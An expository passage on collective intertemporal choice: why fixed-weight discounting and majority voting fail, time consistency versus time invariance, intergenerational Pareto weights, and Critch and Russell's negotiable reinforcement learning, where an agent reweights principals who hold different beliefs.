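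A compromise discount factor fails because it can overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose one person cares only about the first of three periods, another cares equally about all three, and the group uses a discount factor of 1/2. A change that adds 1 unit to the first period, takes 6 from the second and adds 6 to the third is worth 1 to each person, but the group values it at $1 - 3 + 1.5 = -0.5$ and rejects it.

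Majority voting has a different problem. Suppose a third voter with a discount factor of 1/2 joins, and the group chooses among no change, the change (+1, −6, +6) and another change, (+2, −6, +3).

| Voter's discount factor | No change | (+1, −6, +6) | (+2, −6, +3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | **2** |
| 1/2 | **0** | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | **1** | −1 |

A majority prefers (+1, −6, +6) to no change, another prefers (+2, −6, +3) to (+1, −6, +6), and a third prefers no change to (+2, −6, +3). These majority preferences form a cycle, so the voter with the median discount factor does not decide the outcome.

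Stéphane Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that if a planner ignores the past, respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent, individual utilities must be additive and social welfare must be a linear combination of them. For social preferences to be stationary as well, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

### Consistent or the same every day

Whether groups are doomed to inconsistency depends on the definition. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, separate three properties:

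- **Time consistency.** This is dynamic consistency under another name: today's best plan is still best tomorrow.
- **Time invariance.** Tomorrow's planner ranks futures from tomorrow in the same way as today's planner ranks futures from today.
- **Stationarity.** Today's planner ranks two futures the same way if both start a day later.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A weighted sum with unequal discount factors is not stationary, so it can be time-consistent or time-invariant but not both. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity with time invariance, which is why they find that only a dictatorship meets it.

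Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum is time-consistent in the narrower sense exactly when each person's weight is proportional to $w_i\gamma_i^t$. This is Pitis's rule for constant discount factors, which Millner and Heal reached five years earlier. Using these changing weights and counting only people's future utility leads to the same decisions as using constant weights and counting their discounted utility over their whole lives.

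Millner and Heal defend the changing weights with an example. Identical twins, Ada and Bertha, inherit a fortune at age 60, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ada, who is impatient, spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner sees two people with equal claims and unequal wealth, and gives Ada some of Bertha's savings. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

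The example also makes the dominance of patient people look less troubling. Bertha has more at 70 because Ada had more at 61. But this defence works only if the same people are present throughout. When a nation decides in each generation how much oil to extract, the impatient people who benefited early are not the ones who go without later. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes such decisions more realistically, though they do not claim time invariance makes the decisions right.

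In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose between streams of payments on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed present bias, and less than 2% were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal point out that Jackson and Yariv didn't ask anyone to reconsider a choice later. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against stationarity, but it doesn't show that the planners would have abandoned their plans.

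### Unanimity across generations

Weakening the Pareto condition also lets a planner keep a constant discount factor. In *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, Feng and Ke (2018) require the planner to follow a unanimous preference only if everyone in every generation shares it. They show that a planner can meet this condition, discount exponentially and still take every individual into account.

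A short calculation shows why. Suppose that each generation contains a person of type $i$, who gives a weight of $\gamma_i^k$ to utility $k$ steps ahead and none to the past. Let the planner give a weight of 1 to the first such person and a weight of

$$\gamma_\Sigma^{\,t-1}\,(\gamma_\Sigma - \gamma_i)$$

to the one born at step $t \ge 1$. The total weight on utility at step 1 is then $\gamma_i$ from the first person plus $\gamma_\Sigma - \gamma_i$ from the second, which adds up to $\gamma_\Sigma$. Continuing in this way, the total at step $t$ is $\gamma_\Sigma^{\,t}$. Every type ends up with the same discount factor, so the planner has an ordinary Bellman equation. The weights are all positive only if $\gamma_\Sigma$ is higher than every $\gamma_i$, so the planner has to be more patient than anyone in the group.

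The drawback is that the planner may overrule everyone now alive. In the work-and-play example, suppose a lottery gives a 60% chance of always working and a 40% chance of always playing. Its play and work values are 0.4 and 1.8, compared with 0.5 and 2.7 for playing once and then working forever, so both members of the first generation prefer to play once and then work. From the second step on, however, that plan has a play value of 0, while the lottery still has 0.4. The next generation's lover of play would object to the plan, so the planner is free to choose the lottery.

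### Different beliefs

Fixed weights can also fail when people disagree about probabilities, a case that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives what happens when two people with different beliefs build a machine to act for both of them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour.

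A robot that splits the cake gives each of them 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both prefer this plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

No fixed weights lead to the bet. Once the robot sees the cake, the colour has no further effect on anyone's utility. If the robot puts weight $r$ on Alice's utility and $1-r$ on Bob's, it gives Alice the whole cake when $r$ is above 2/3, gives Bob the whole cake when $r$ is below 1/3, and splits it in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these options tie, but no way of breaking the tie lets both people expect 27.

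To find the right weights, write down what the robot maximizes before it sees the cake. If $U_i(a)$ is person $i$'s utility from action $a$ and $P_i(o)$ is the probability that person $i$ assigns to observation $o$, the objective is

$$w_1 \sum_o P_1(o)\, U_1(a_o) + w_2 \sum_o P_2(o)\, U_2(a_o),$$

where $a_o$ is the action after observation $o$. Each action appears only in the terms for its own observation, so the robot can choose them separately. After observing $o$, it should maximize

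$$w_1 P_1(o)\, U_1(a) + w_2 P_2(o)\, U_2(a).$$

Each person's weight is therefore multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened. If the initial weights are equal and the cake is red, the new weights are in the ratio 9 to 1, and Alice gets the whole cake. If Alice and Bob were only 60% sure, the ratio would be 6 to 4 and the robot would split the cake. Both would want this, since each would expect only 18 from the bet.

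The weights keep changing as observations accumulate. Suppose one person believes the probability of rain each day is 0.9, another believes it is 0.1, and both treat the days as independent.

| Weather observed | Weight factor, person 1 | Weight factor, person 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 |
| Rain, rain | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 to 1 |
| Rain, dry | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 to 1 |
| Rain, dry, dry | 0.009 | 0.081 | 1 to 9 |

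The calculation resembles Bayes' rule. Critch and Russell show that the robot behaves as if a coin toss at the start had decided whose beliefs and utilities were the real ones, and as if it were learning the result from its observations.

Different beliefs and different discount factors fit into a single Bellman equation. If everyone can observe the state and person $i$ believes in transition probabilities $P_i$, the same steps as before give

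$$V(s,\mathbf{w}) = \max_a \left\{ \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} V(s',\mathbf{w}') \right\}, \qquad w_i' = w_i\,\gamma_i\,P_i(s' \mid s,a).$$

The sum over next states has no probabilities in front of it because the new weights already contain them. The weights now depend on what has happened, not just on the date, so the planner has to store them, or at least their ratios.

### When the agent knows more

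The bet looks good to Alice and Bob only because they disagree. Whatever the colour of the cake, the bet gives one person a utility of 30 and the other 0, for a total of 30, while splitting the cake gives a total of 40. If the robot knows that the two colours are equally likely, it can calculate that each person's true expected utility is 15 from the bet and 20 from half a cake. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because people support the same plan for reasons that cannot all be right.

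Pitis raises this objection against a 2018 paper by Desai, Critch and Russell that extended negotiable reinforcement learning. When the agent has better information than the people it serves, the bargain is socially suboptimal, so Pitis recommends trying to bring people's probabilities together instead. If the agent evaluates everyone's utility with its own probabilities, the weights no longer depend on who predicted better, and if people have equal discount factors, the objective is again an ordinary weighted sum of their utilities.

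Critch and Russell assume that this effort has already failed. In their model, Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and both must agree to the robot's policy before it starts. From their point of view, a robot that splits the cake gives each of them 20 when they could expect 27. Critch and Russell worry that people, companies or countries that find a shared AI system unattractive will build separate ones, and that countries might then race to develop them.

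Even a bargain that both sides accept may not last. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and would gain from cancelling the agreement. Critch and Russell accept that such contracts work only if people remain willing to honour them after losing. With repeated observations, someone whose predictions are repeatedly wrong loses influence over all later decisions, including those unrelated to the original disagreement.
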